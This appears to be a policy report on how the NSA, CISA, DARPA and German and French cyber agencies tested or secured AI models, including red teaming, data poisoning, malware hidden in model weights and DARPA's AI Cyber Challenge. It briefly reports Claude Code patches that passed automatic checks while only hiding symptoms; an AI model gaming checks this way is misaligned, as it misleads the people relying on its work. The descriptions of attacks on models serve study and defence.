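Suppose a shipyard that works for the Navy wants to use an AI model to sort its maintenance records. An evaluator who follows the NSA's definition would check whether a spy could plant false records, copy the model or get it to reveal when a submarine will be in dock. An evaluator from one of the institutes would test whether the same model could break into the shipyard's network. Both might call their work "red teaming", which means testing something by playing the attacker, though only the NSA's evaluator would be attacking the model itself.

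The definition is loose enough to cover some misuse, since a model that helps a criminal write an exploit is arguably "doing the wrong thing". *AI Security Center keeps DOD at cusp of rapidly emerging technology* (Clark, 2024) reports that in September 2024 Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, spoke of defending models "to ensure that they're being used properly". Nakasone's own explanation was narrower. He said AI security required understanding the weaknesses of AI systems and the foreign intelligence threats to them, and he wanted to keep foreigners from stealing American models. In all of these accounts, AI was the target of an attack, and the attacker could be using any tools.

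### Guidance for organisations that run AI

The center published its first guidance on 15 April 2024. NSA (2024) describes it as advice for defence companies and owners of national security systems that run AI built by others. CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, including the NCSC, also signed it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Launches Guidance for Secure AI Deployment*, the recommendations fall into three groups: prepare a secure environment for the system, protect it continuously, and operate and maintain it securely.

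In May 2025 the center and its partners published guidance on best practices for the data that organisations use to train and run AI (NSA, 2025). The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), one of the partners, lists the main risks as the data supply chain (where the data comes from and who has handled it), maliciously altered ("poisoned") data, and data drift. Drift occurs when the data a system receives gradually stops resembling its training data, which makes its answers worse and can happen without an attacker.

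Neither publication contains a capability evaluation. An organisation could follow every recommendation in both and still not know whether its model could find a software flaw or take over a network. The guidance is useful anyway, because a bank that uses a chatbot has to protect its data whether or not the chatbot can hack.

In its April 2024 release, the NSA listed "model testing and red teaming" among the subjects of the center's future guidance, along with incident response and data security. Testing was therefore on the center's agenda six months before the White House told it to test offensive capability. Given the center's definition of AI security, however, the planned guidance was probably about how to test whether a model withstands attack. Writing guidance for others is also very different from running the tests.

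The center addressed hackers' use of AI by sharing intelligence. Kristina Walter, head of the Collaboration Center, told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was forming a small number of partnerships with the leading AI companies. The NSA would share what it knew about foreign states that attacked AI systems or tried to misuse them, so that the companies could disrupt the activity. Her team also planned to publish joint advisories with the companies. Through these partnerships, a company could learn that a foreign group was abusing its chatbot, but the NSA would learn what the company's next chatbot could do only if the company chose to tell it.

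Walter insisted that the Collaboration Center's work with companies played no part in American offensive operations. That assurance probably made it easier for companies to cooperate. He would have found it harder to give if the center had also been measuring how well the companies' models could attack networks, because the results would have been useful to the NSA's own hackers.

### The order to test how well models hack

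President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 on 24 October 2024. He had asked for it a year earlier in Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, which he signed two days before the Bletchley summit opened.

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the NSA 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to develop a capability for "rapid systematic classified testing", working through the AI Security Center and in coordination with US AISI. The tests would cover models' capacity to detect, create or worsen offensive cyber threats, and would assess how far AI could speed up hacking if people misused it. The NCSC's analysts had graded this effect, called uplift, by expert judgement nine months before the memorandum, and the American government now wanted it measured.

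Secrecy has practical advantages for a tester. The NSA could ask a model to look for a software flaw only the agency knows about, so the answer could not be in the model's training data. It could also compare the model's performance with that of the agency's own hackers, or include in its tests techniques it has seen foreign states use but does not want to reveal. Testers who publish their methods have to rely on flaws that are already public or pay somebody to build new ones.

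The White House gave US AISI a larger role than the NSA:

- It would be the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing.
- It would lead unclassified testing before release, including for cyber risks.
- It had 180 days to try to test at least two unreleased models, and had to include their ability to help with offensive cyber operations.
- It would write guidance for developers on how to measure whether a model could automate such operations.

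Other agencies had to send the institute their test results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer. The NSA was therefore supposed to add a classified supplement to a civilian institute's programme.

Agencies could also test models outside this programme. The White House let them evaluate models that they might buy, even before release, and excluded the institute from judging whether a model suited national security work. The NSA could therefore examine a model it wanted for its own analysts or hackers without involving the institute. It would be testing whether the model was good enough to use, which for a hacking unit is much the same as testing how dangerous it is.

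The order to the NSA was two sentences long. The Department of Energy, which had to build tests for nuclear and radiological risks, received much fuller instructions. It had to set up automated tests, enable human experts to probe models, and arrange the technical and legal means of moving models into secure facilities. It also had to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model and report to the president every year on its results and methods. The public text set no date for the NSA's first test and required no annual report. The White House may have put such details in a classified annex, which dealt with adversaries' use of AI, or may have assumed that the NSA needed less direction.

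### The TRAINS taskforce

Less than four weeks later, on 20 November 2024, US AISI announced a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the taskforce as a way of carrying out the memorandum. The institute chaired it, and the first members included the NSA, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories.

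Each member would contribute expertise, equipment and other resources. Together they would develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess national security risks and run red-teaming exercises. PNNL, one of the ten laboratories, announced its membership that December (PNNL, 2024).

The taskforce gave the NSA a regular way to influence the institute's tests, but the published results show little sign that it did. The institute's published cyber evaluations relied mainly on public challenges and university benchmarks, and they do not appear to use an intelligence agency's methods. NSA staff may have advised on these evaluations, and the agency may have contributed to others that the institute did not publish.

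### What Congress left out

A Senate draft of June 2024, listed in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), would have required the center to run a subsidised test bed. Researchers from companies and universities could have used it to study commercial models in a secure environment if the models' owners consented. Other federal agencies could have used it if they paid the costs. The NSA could have restricted what researchers published only to protect classified or proprietary information. The draft would also have required the center to coordinate with US AISI.

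This was still a plan for research on AI security, so it might not have led to any hacking evaluations. But a secure facility with commercial models, access for outside researchers and a link to the institute would have been a good place to run them.

Congress dropped both the test bed and the duty to coordinate from the law it passed in December 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center* reproduces the final text, which gives the center two specific functions: to write guidance against attempts to manipulate AI systems or extract information about them, and to promote secure use of AI by defence contractors and the managers of national security systems. Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions* (2024) noted that the center had already started on both.

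Two months after the White House told the center to test models for offensive capability, Congress passed a law that did not mention such tests. A general clause lets the NSA's director add other functions, so the tests were legal, but only the White House's order required them. The law also bars the director from closing the center for three years and requires a report explaining the reasons before any later closure.

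### After the change of president

President Trump took office a month before the NSA's deadline. He rescinded Executive Order 14110 on his first day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but did not then replace the memorandum that had followed from it. Presidential directives stay in force under a new president unless a later directive supersedes them or their text provides otherwise, according to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025). The order for the NSA to build the tests therefore seems to have stood for another 16 months.

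There appears to be no public record of whether the NSA met the deadline, and no results of its testing from this period are public. This is only weak evidence that the agency missed the deadline, because the memorandum asked for classified tests and did not require the NSA to publish anything. US AISI, by contrast, published its evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The NSA was still disclosing little in August 2026, when its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the government's new voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

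The taskforce continued after the change of president and the renaming of the institute. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. That month CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (Digital Watch, *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*). The agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies could take part through TRAINS. An NSA specialist could therefore help test an unreleased model under an agreement that the institute had negotiated.

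The center worked with CAISI on evaluations, according to press reports cited in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, published in June 2026 by Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government. It is unclear from the reports which of the two designed the tests. In the same period, the center was the main source of technical advice for a project to put commercial models on highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*.

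In June 2026 Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) said previous administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". It told the center to help willing companies protect their best models, for example from distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. It also asked the NSA's director and the director of national intelligence for standard methods of testing AI for national security. It did not repeat the earlier order to measure how well models hack, but a separate executive order that month gave the NSA a much larger role in that work.

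The new memorandum defined "AI security" as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. The official meaning had hardly changed since Nakasone's speech nearly three years earlier.

### Whether the NSA needed the order

The center's origins are good evidence that the NSA would have worked on protecting AI systems even if the institutes had never existed. Before either institute was announced, the agency had studied the problem, had staff working on it and had announced the center. Its reason was the theft of American technology, which would have concerned an intelligence agency anyway.

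How the testing began is much weaker evidence that the NSA would have tested models' hacking ability without the institutes. In its first year the center produced guidance and partnerships, but none of its published work included such a test. The order to test models came from the White House, after UK AISI had been testing them for months and the American institute had begun to do so. The order also made the American institute a partner in designing the tests and a recipient of the results. If the NSA had already been running its own programme, the president would probably have asked it to share the results rather than to "develop the capability".

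That wording does not settle whether the NSA had already begun testing, because officials sometimes order things that already exist. In December 2024 Congress gave the NSA 90 days to "establish" an AI Security Center that had been open for more than a year. The White House may likewise have been formalising tests that the NSA had already begun, or asking for them to be faster and more systematic.

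The order might also have come without the institutes. Biden commissioned the memorandum two days before the American institute was announced, and the memorandum assigned nuclear testing to the Department of Energy because it already had the expertise and secure facilities. With no institute at NIST, the administration would probably have looked for an existing agency to test for cyber risks too, and the NSA was the obvious candidate. The NSA could then have received all of the cyber testing, perhaps as early as October 2024. But it would have had to win the developers' cooperation itself, and the memorandum would not have required anyone to test in the open.

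The center was only one part of the NSA. Its job was to protect AI, and it dealt with companies on the understanding that it took no part in offensive operations. If people at the NSA were trying out models as hacking tools in 2023, they were more likely to be in the units that break into foreign networks. Those units, like their British counterparts, could have secretly tested models that were already on sale.

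## CISA and DARPA: measuring AI as a tool for defenders

The NSA has published no results from any tests of how well AI models could hack in 2023 and 2024. Two other American agencies tested AI on software flaws in that period and published their findings. CISA tried commercial products on government networks. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, held a contest for programs that find and repair flaws without human help. Both agencies wanted to know what AI could do for defenders and were not looking for catastrophic risks.

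### CISA's roadmap and the joint guidelines

In November 2023, CISA published a roadmap for its work on AI through the end of 2024 (CISA 2023). The agency planned to use AI itself, help others secure their AI systems, protect critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI, cooperate with other agencies and countries, and recruit people who understood the technology. Some of these tasks came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Others extended CISA's existing campaign for software that is "secure by design", meaning that manufacturers take responsibility for security instead of leaving it to their customers.

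CISA defined AI security more broadly than the NSA did, and explicitly included attackers' use of AI. But it planned to deal with that threat by sharing information, holding exercises and publishing guides to the risks, and it proposed to judge its progress by counting publications and meetings. The hands-on testing it planned was for its own use of AI. It would create a test bed for tools it might adopt, and explore whether AI could detect flaws in critical government software. CISA's plan did not require it to measure how much a new model would help a hacker.

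On 27 November the NCSC and CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which 21 other agencies, including the NSA, endorsed. The guidelines cover AI systems from design to daily operation. Under them, developers should, for example, record where their training data came from, protect the finished model from theft and watch for hostile inputs. They should release a model only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation", such as red teaming.

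The agencies left that evaluation to the developers and put safety tests outside the scope of the guidelines. Most of their advice was about stopping people from attacking a model or stealing from it. The British government had founded UK AISI the same month, partly because no outsider could verify the tests that companies ran on their own models.

The Bletchley summit had some influence on the guidelines. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W wrote for the NCSC that the summit had stressed the importance of secure design, the main principle behind the guidelines. The reading list also includes *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by the Center for AI Safety. But the NCSC had already published principles for securing machine learning in 2022, and CISA (2023) emphasized in its announcement that the new advice applied to all AI systems, "not just frontier models". The agencies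 would probably have written similar guidelines without the summit, although collecting 23 signatures might have taken longer.

### A trial of AI products on government networks

CISA's test of AI also began with Executive Order 14110. According to DefenseScoop, Biden told the defence and homeland security departments each to run a pilot that used AI, such as large language models, to find and fix flaws in critical government systems. The order was mostly about making AI safe, but the pilots were for ordinary network defence. The order set a deadline, but CISA had listed similar work in its roadmap and might have run a trial anyway.

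CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection* describes the trial, which ran from late 2023 to early 2024. CISA wanted to know whether security products that use AI detect flaws better than those that do not. Its staff tried the AI products during security assessments of federal networks and in a controlled environment. They chose a task with a correct answer they could define and check, and a service that CISA already offered. They focused on newer kinds of product, such as those built on language models, and considered only products available by the end of 2023.

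CISA concluded that AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools. Some products took analysts a lot of time to learn and might bring only a negligible improvement, and some behaved unpredictably in ways that were hard to diagnose. CISA sent its report to the White House on 26 July 2024, 270 days after Biden signed the order. The public version is a short fact sheet that names no products and gives no detection rates, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison or tell how well the AI products performed in it.

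The conclusion was plausible for the products of 2023 but soon went out of date. By June 2026, British departments had used AI models to produce 407 findings in a month-long trial. The next month, *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (Tarre, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that a CISA team was running Anthropic's Mythos model on federal source code and had already found several flaws. Unlike a single trial of products, UK AISI's practice of running the same tests on successive models shows roughly when an ability appears.

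CISA also evaluated AI products as a buyer would, to see whether they were worth using. If one had found twice as many flaws as its rivals, CISA could have inferred that attackers would benefit too, but nobody had asked it to measure by how much.

### Exercises, a playbook and a smaller agency

According to CISA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency also held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents, on 13 June 2024. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through how they would respond to an invented emergency. A company might learn whom to call if someone tampers with its model, or how long its lawyers would take to approve the call. Nobody has to attack anything, so the exercise shows how well people would cooperate but not what a model can do.

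The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* addresses the same problem. CISA describes it as a guide for AI companies and their customers on voluntarily sharing security information with the agency and its partners. As with the NSA's partnerships, the companies decide what to tell CISA.

By November 2024 CISA had given itself a supporting role in testing AI. In *AI Red Teaming*, Bawa and Jonathan Spring, then CISA's deputy chief AI officer, argued that red teaming of AI belongs within the established practice of software testing. According to ExecutiveGov, they also said that CISA supplemented the work of government, industry and universities on testing before release, and gave technical support for security testing after release. CISA joined the American institute's TRAINS taskforce that month. Its officials evidently saw AI as another kind of software to secure, and were content to let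 others lead on testing unreleased models.

CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. The effect on its AI work is hard to separate from that of the change in policy, because President Trump had also rescinded the order behind the pilot. CISA has since marked the roadmap as archived, but it covered only 2023 and 2024 and would have expired anyway. The cuts probably made it harder for CISA to keep its promise to continue testing new tools, which takes skilled staff year after year. They cannot explain why CISA asked such a narrow question in the pilot, because the pilot ended before the cuts.

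The Mythos trial shows that some hands-on work survived the cuts or restarted after them. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the White House set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI, under Executive Order 14409, and CISA helps manage it. Like the trial, this work involves repairing flaws.

### Machines that attacked each other

DARPA tested automated hacking in its Cyber Grand Challenge from 2014 to 2016, when language models were of no use for such work. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that fully automatic systems competed on programs written for the contest and its custom operating system. Each system had to write exploits against its opponents' programs and patches to protect its own.

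DARPA had therefore scored machines on their ability to attack seven years before the Bletchley summit, for reasons unrelated to fears of AI catastrophe. This is some of the best evidence that the American government would have measured automated hacking without an AI safety institute. But the scores were a poor measure of how well the machines could attack real targets, because nobody outside the contest used the software they attacked.

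DARPA's successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real software and left out the attacks. DARPA launched it in August 2023, three months before the summit, and ARPA-H, a government agency that funds health research, joined later as a partner. Teams had to build a "cyber reasoning system", a program that finds and repairs flaws in open-source software with no human help. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems to the public. That requirement would have been harder to justify if the systems had also written working exploits for software that hospitals and power companies use.

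### How DARPA kept score

Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024, and seven reached the final a year later, where their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers hid 63 flaws in well-known programs such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on historical ones, so that a language model could not just reproduce an answer from its training data. UK AISI commissions private tasks for the same reason.

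A system could submit three basic kinds of work:

- a proof of vulnerability, meaning an input that makes the program crash or misbehave, worth up to 2 points
- a patch that removes the flaw and leaves the program working, worth up to 6 points
- a verdict on whether a report from an automatic code scanner was genuine, worth up to 1 point

Points lost value with time. If T was the length of the challenge and t the time remaining, a submission earned its maximum multiplied by

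0.5 + t / (2T).

A team earned a bonus of half the combined score of a proof and its patch for linking them correctly, and lost the same amount for a wrong link. The organisers then multiplied a team's points for each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r was the share of its submissions that were accurate.

Suppose a system proves a flaw at the start of a 12-hour challenge and submits a patch with six hours left. It gets 2 points for the proof, 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 for the patch and 3.25 for linking them, for a total of 9.75. If half its submissions in the challenge were wrong, the multiplier is 0.9375 and the score falls to about 9.1. The rules tolerated some mistakes but penalized systems that sent developers many false alarms.

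These weights suited a maintainer who wants working software better than someone worried about attackers, who have no use for patches. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs but finished sixth, largely because of a bug in the part of its system that submitted patches.

### What the systems found

The table combines results from DARPA (2024) and from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

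| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Every finalist found at least one real flaw that the organisers had not planted. The teams also wrote 11 patches for real flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, of which the systems had patched 12. DARPA first said that the final contained 70 planted flaws, then corrected this to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86%.

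The totals combine the work of all seven systems, so they overstate what any one system could do. The winner, Team Atlanta, earned 79.6 points for proofs worth at most 2 points each, so it found at least 40 flaws. The team, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million.

The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison understates the systems' cost per flaw, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful proof, patch, verdict or linked set, so one flaw could count several times for each team. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws, planted and real, that DARPA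 counted. That figure overstates the cost for a single system, since seven systems were searching for the same flaws.

Zhang and colleagues examined how much of this success was due to AI, and found that an ordinary fuzzer could discover 34 of the 63 planted flaws. A fuzzer is a program that feeds software altered inputs until something breaks, and it needs no language model. The team includes Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped to organise the contest, so they had no obvious reason to play down the results.

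The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of that improvement. Some faulty code runs only when the program receives, say, a correctly structured PDF file with certain data inside. The fuzzer's random changes almost never produce such a file. A model can read the code, work out what input the program requires and write a short script to create the file.

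The final ranking is an even weaker measure of AI. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through, and Team Atlanta built most of its lead after that. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

Patches were also less trustworthy than the totals suggest. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check. Some of these only hid the symptom, for example by adding an arbitrary limit to a loop that should have ended by itself. The finalists mostly did better, but wrong patches were common among theirs too.

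### Systems on sale and models before release

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in credits to use their models to build their systems, along with technical support. Microsoft contributed expertise and cloud credits. The companies were willing to help a defence agency test AI on software flaws without any discussion of catastrophic risk. But they were giving away access to products they already sold, and they could expect good publicity from a contest about protecting hospitals. This help is weak evidence that they would have given DARPA an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, as they later did for the institutes.

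DARPA also tested whole systems, which makes it hard to learn about any particular model. One finalist's system had 53 components, and most teams combined models from several companies. According to Zhang and colleagues, about $55,000 of the roughly $79,000 teams spent on models in the final went to Anthropic. This may reflect Claude's quality, its price or the habits of two teams that accounted for most of the spending. Trail of Bits, which came second, avoided the most advanced reasoning models because it thought cheaper ones would be good enough for well-defined jobs.

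The improvement between the two rounds is similarly hard to attribute to better models alone. The systems' detection rate for planted flaws more than doubled in a year, and better models surely helped. But the teams had also spent that year improving their systems, and the organisers had written new challenges and relaxed some technical restrictions. When UK AISI reports that a new model completes more steps of the same network attack than the previous one did, the improvement has fewer other possible causes.

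DARPA was more open than the institutes in that it set out to publish the systems, challenges and scoring data for anyone to check or reuse. UK AISI keeps many of its tasks private. DARPA's approach gave software maintainers a free tool to download, but it also means that later models may have been trained on the answers.

### From a crash to a break-in

Defenders of the agencies could argue, largely correctly, that DARPA had measured nearly the same ability as the institutes, because finding a flaw and proving it is most of an attacker's work. A proof of vulnerability is often the starting point for an exploit, and ExploitBench, the benchmark that UK AISI and CAISI used on Kimi K3, gives its first credit for crashing the program. DARPA's results gave readers in August 2025 good reason to expect attackers to find new flaws faster. The NCSC had forecast the same thing that May without reporting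 a test.

But a flaw that crashes a program may not let an attacker break in. Most of the real flaws that Zhang and colleagues describe would make a program stop or run out of memory, which is a nuisance and sometimes a serious one. Only a few, such as buffer overflows in curl and Wireshark, are the kind that attackers have traditionally used to take control of a machine. A contest that stopped at the crash, without testing the later stages, would have made the models look much more alike. Kimi K3 earned partial credit but never managed to run code of its choice, which the most capable models often did.

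DARPA also gave the systems help that an attacker may lack: the source code and a small test program, called a harness, that fed inputs directly to the part under examination. The systems did not have to get into a network, move between its machines or find anything worth stealing. Many intruders do those things without ever needing a new flaw. The contest was therefore most informative about zero-days and provided almost no evidence about the attacks that the NCSC saw most often.

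DARPA could have run something close to an institute's evaluation of one important skill without much difficulty. Zhang and colleagues spent only $120 on model fees to run Claude Code on all 63 planted flaws, and it produced a correct patch for 33 of them. They gave it a working proof of each flaw, so its task was easier than the finalists'. DARPA could have repeated this test with every leading model and awarded points for working exploits, as it had in 2016. It had the money, the challenges and the companies' cooperation, but its aim was to give software maintainers better tools, which didn't require ranking the models by how dangerous they were.

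## Cyber agencies in countries with a late institute or none

Other governments' cyber agencies faced the same models and many of the same attackers as the NCSC and the NSA, but for months or years their countries had no AI safety institute to test the models. If cyber agencies eventually start testing models on their own, some of these agencies should have done so.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and France's ANSSI only defend networks. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is a signals-intelligence agency, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and New Zealand's NCSC are each part of one. All five have warned about AI-enabled attacks, but none is known to have published a test of how well a model can hack.

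| Country and agency | AI safety institute | Agency's work on AI-enabled attacks | Agency's own tests of models' hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Cyber Centre | Announced November 2024 | National threat assessment, October 2024; Five Eyes statement, June 2026 | None known |
| France, ANSSI | Announced January 2025, with ANSSI as a member | Threat summary, February 2026 | None known |
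| Australia, ASD | Announced November 2025 | Five Eyes statement, June 2026 | None known |
| Germany, BSI | Decided June 2026, launched August 2026 | Study, April 2024; annual report, 2026 | None published; BSI staff now examine models for the institute |
| New Zealand, NCSC | None known | Note on Claude Mythos Preview, 2026; Five Eyes statement, June 2026 | None known |

Germany is the most informative case because it has a technically strong cyber agency and went longest without an institute before founding one.

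### Germany's study of April 2024

The BSI published *How is AI changing the cyber threat landscape?* on 23 April 2024, three months after the British NCSC's first assessment and more than two years before Germany decided to set up an institute. The BSI evidently did not need a national institute to become interested in AI-enabled hacking, though its staff could already read British work on the subject.

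According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2024), the BSI's researchers identified AI applications that attackers could already get, then considered how the threat might develop. This is closer to testing than the NCSC analysts' intelligence judgement, because other people can check whether the tools exist. But a survey of tools covers only what somebody has already built. It can miss what a model would do if a skilled person connected it to the right software, which the institutes try to find out.

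heise online's *BSI*, a news report based on exclusive early access to the study, describes the findings in some detail. The BSI saw attackers using language models mainly for social engineering and for writing malicious code. Phishing had reached an "unprecedented quality", so looking for spelling mistakes was no longer enough to catch it. Models could write simple malware, but the researchers had found none that could write advanced, previously unknown malware by itself. Nor had they found one that could discover and exploit zero-days independently.

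Some of the threats they described were more specific than anything in the NCSC's assessment. Attackers were training models on leaked passwords, which gave them better guesses than a dictionary would. AI had also become much better at solving captchas, the puzzles websites use to block bots. And criminals could hide malware inside an AI model. A model is largely a huge file of numbers, and small changes to many of them barely affect its answers, so a company could download a model with malware stored in those numbers and see it work normally.

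The BSI wrote that no tool could yet handle everything from choosing a target to breaking in. It added that agents able to compromise "any infrastructure" independently did not exist and were unlikely to in the near future. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview took over a small practice company network without help. The BSI's forecast was still literally correct, since no model can break into every kind of system. But because the forecast was about "any" infrastructure, it could stay correct long after agents had become dangerous to ordinary companies.

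heise online found the BSI "strikingly less alarmist" than the NCSC, which it described as having predicted massive problems. That is a little unfair to the NCSC, whose chief executive had called the change evolutionary. The two agencies agreed on most points, including the improvement in phishing and the limits on advanced malware.

They differed more in their assumptions. The NCSC had assumed only that there would be no breakthrough in "transformative AI". Claudia Plattner, the BSI's president, said her agency assumed there would be no significant breakthroughs in AI, "especially large language models", in the near future. This was a much bigger assumption, because better language models were the development most likely to change the BSI's conclusions.

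### The tests the BSI was already developing

The BSI already had experience of testing AI. Plattner (2024), in *Herausforderungen der Künstlichen Intelligenz im Kontext der Cybersicherheitsentwicklung*, a set of slides dated four days before the study, described the work of the agency's AI competence centre. Its staff developed criteria, methods and tools for testing whether AI systems were secure and trustworthy, which they aimed to turn into standards. They also monitored new attacks that used AI, but the tests they were developing were for protecting AI systems. The NSA's AI Security Center had divided its work in much the same way.

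The BSI could have tested some models' hacking ability without anyone's permission. Most of the leading models of 2024 and 2025 were commercially available, and the best open-weight ones were free to download. A small test, like the $120 run of Claude Code on DARPA's planted flaws, would also have cost little. Repeating such tests on every important model and building practice networks would have taken more money and more specialists, but an agency that already wrote test methods could have run a modest version.

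Germany had no institute of its own for more than two years after the study, and no German counterpart to UK AISI's evaluations appeared. The BSI may have run such tests without publishing the results, or it may have seen no point in repeating what the British were publishing.

### Mythos and the German institute

The lack of an institute became a political problem in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. Plattner expected the model to significantly affect the cyber threat. But her agency had not been able to test it and knew about it only from personal conversations with the developers, according to *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). UK AISI published an evaluation of the model the same month.

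That June, *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a paper by the technology companies' association Bitkom, called for a world-class German institute, partly because the federal government, it said, didn't know in enough detail what the leading models could do. Bitkom's members would probably rather deal with a research institute than another regulator, but Plattner's own account supports the paper's claim about what the government knew.

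Germany's National Security Council approved the country's AI safety institute on 8 June. DPA reported in *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) that the government took the British institute as its model, and that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the new institute should quickly test new models such as Mythos. Wählisch (2026) recalled in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the idea of an institute had gained wider attention through a public debate about whether somebody might use Mythos to attack the country's financial system.

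The German motive was therefore closer to ordinary security than the British one had been. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, read the council's decision as mainly about the cyber security challenges of advanced models. Catastrophe was also a concern, since DPA lists ensuring that models "do not become dangerous for humanity" among the main aims.

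The German government built the first phase of the institute around two existing agencies, the BSI, which handles cyber security, and the Federal Network Agency, which handles safety more broadly. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) reports that both are examining leading models, especially their cyber capabilities and, increasingly, the risk of losing control of them. The government evidently thought its cyber agency could do this work. But it gave the BSI the job two and a half years after the Bletchley summit, when a model had already alarmed the public and Germany could copy the British institute.

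Even without that example, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos would have caused much of the alarm in Germany. The government might then have told the BSI to test models under its own name, at roughly the same time. It seems much less likely that the government would have done so in 2023 or 2024, when the BSI's own experts saw no reason for alarm.

Pralle and colleagues note that a developer may hesitate to hand over an unreleased model if the recipient, or a colleague in the same agency, could use what they learn against the company. The BSI would have faced this difficulty on its own too, because it has enforcement powers in information security. The Federal Network Agency helps to enforce the EU's AI Act. The institute is not a regulator, and Pralle and colleagues suggest that it might share only general findings with the two agencies. That is hard to do when its first testers come from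 those agencies.

Federal pay rules also make it hard for the German institute to compete with AI companies for specialists. Pralle and colleagues suggest making it a government-owned company, partly to avoid those rules. UK AISI has an annual budget of £66 million and pays better than the rest of the British civil service. Pralle and colleagues write that until the German institute is fully built, Germany's ability to anticipate risks from these models will depend substantially on what institutes abroad are willing to share.

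In its annual report, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026*, the BSI changed its description of Germany's IT security situation from "tense" to "tense to critical" for the year to June 2026. It cited developments in AI and attacks on software flaws.

### France puts its cyber agency inside the institute

France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, shortly before hosting an AI summit in Paris. LNE (2025) lists four members: ANSSI; Inria, a computer-science research institute; PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation; and LNE itself, the national laboratory for measurement and testing. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security leads the institute, according to Indiplomacy. ANSSI has been part of the same secretariat since the agency was created in 2009, according to the presiding member at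 an Assemblée nationale hearing with its director.

Britain's NCSC advises an institute in the science ministry, whereas France's cyber agency, ANSSI, is a founding member of the French institute, INESIA, and both report to the same office. It makes little sense to ask what ANSSI would have done after January 2025 without INESIA, because any testing INESIA does is partly ANSSI's own.

LNE, which is part of INESIA, says it has specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics. France therefore had a public body experienced in testing AI well before anyone proposed an AI safety institute, for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. LNE does not list hacking among its fields. INESIA seems to have been the state's first standing arrangement for bringing LNE's AI testers together with ANSSI's hacking specialists.

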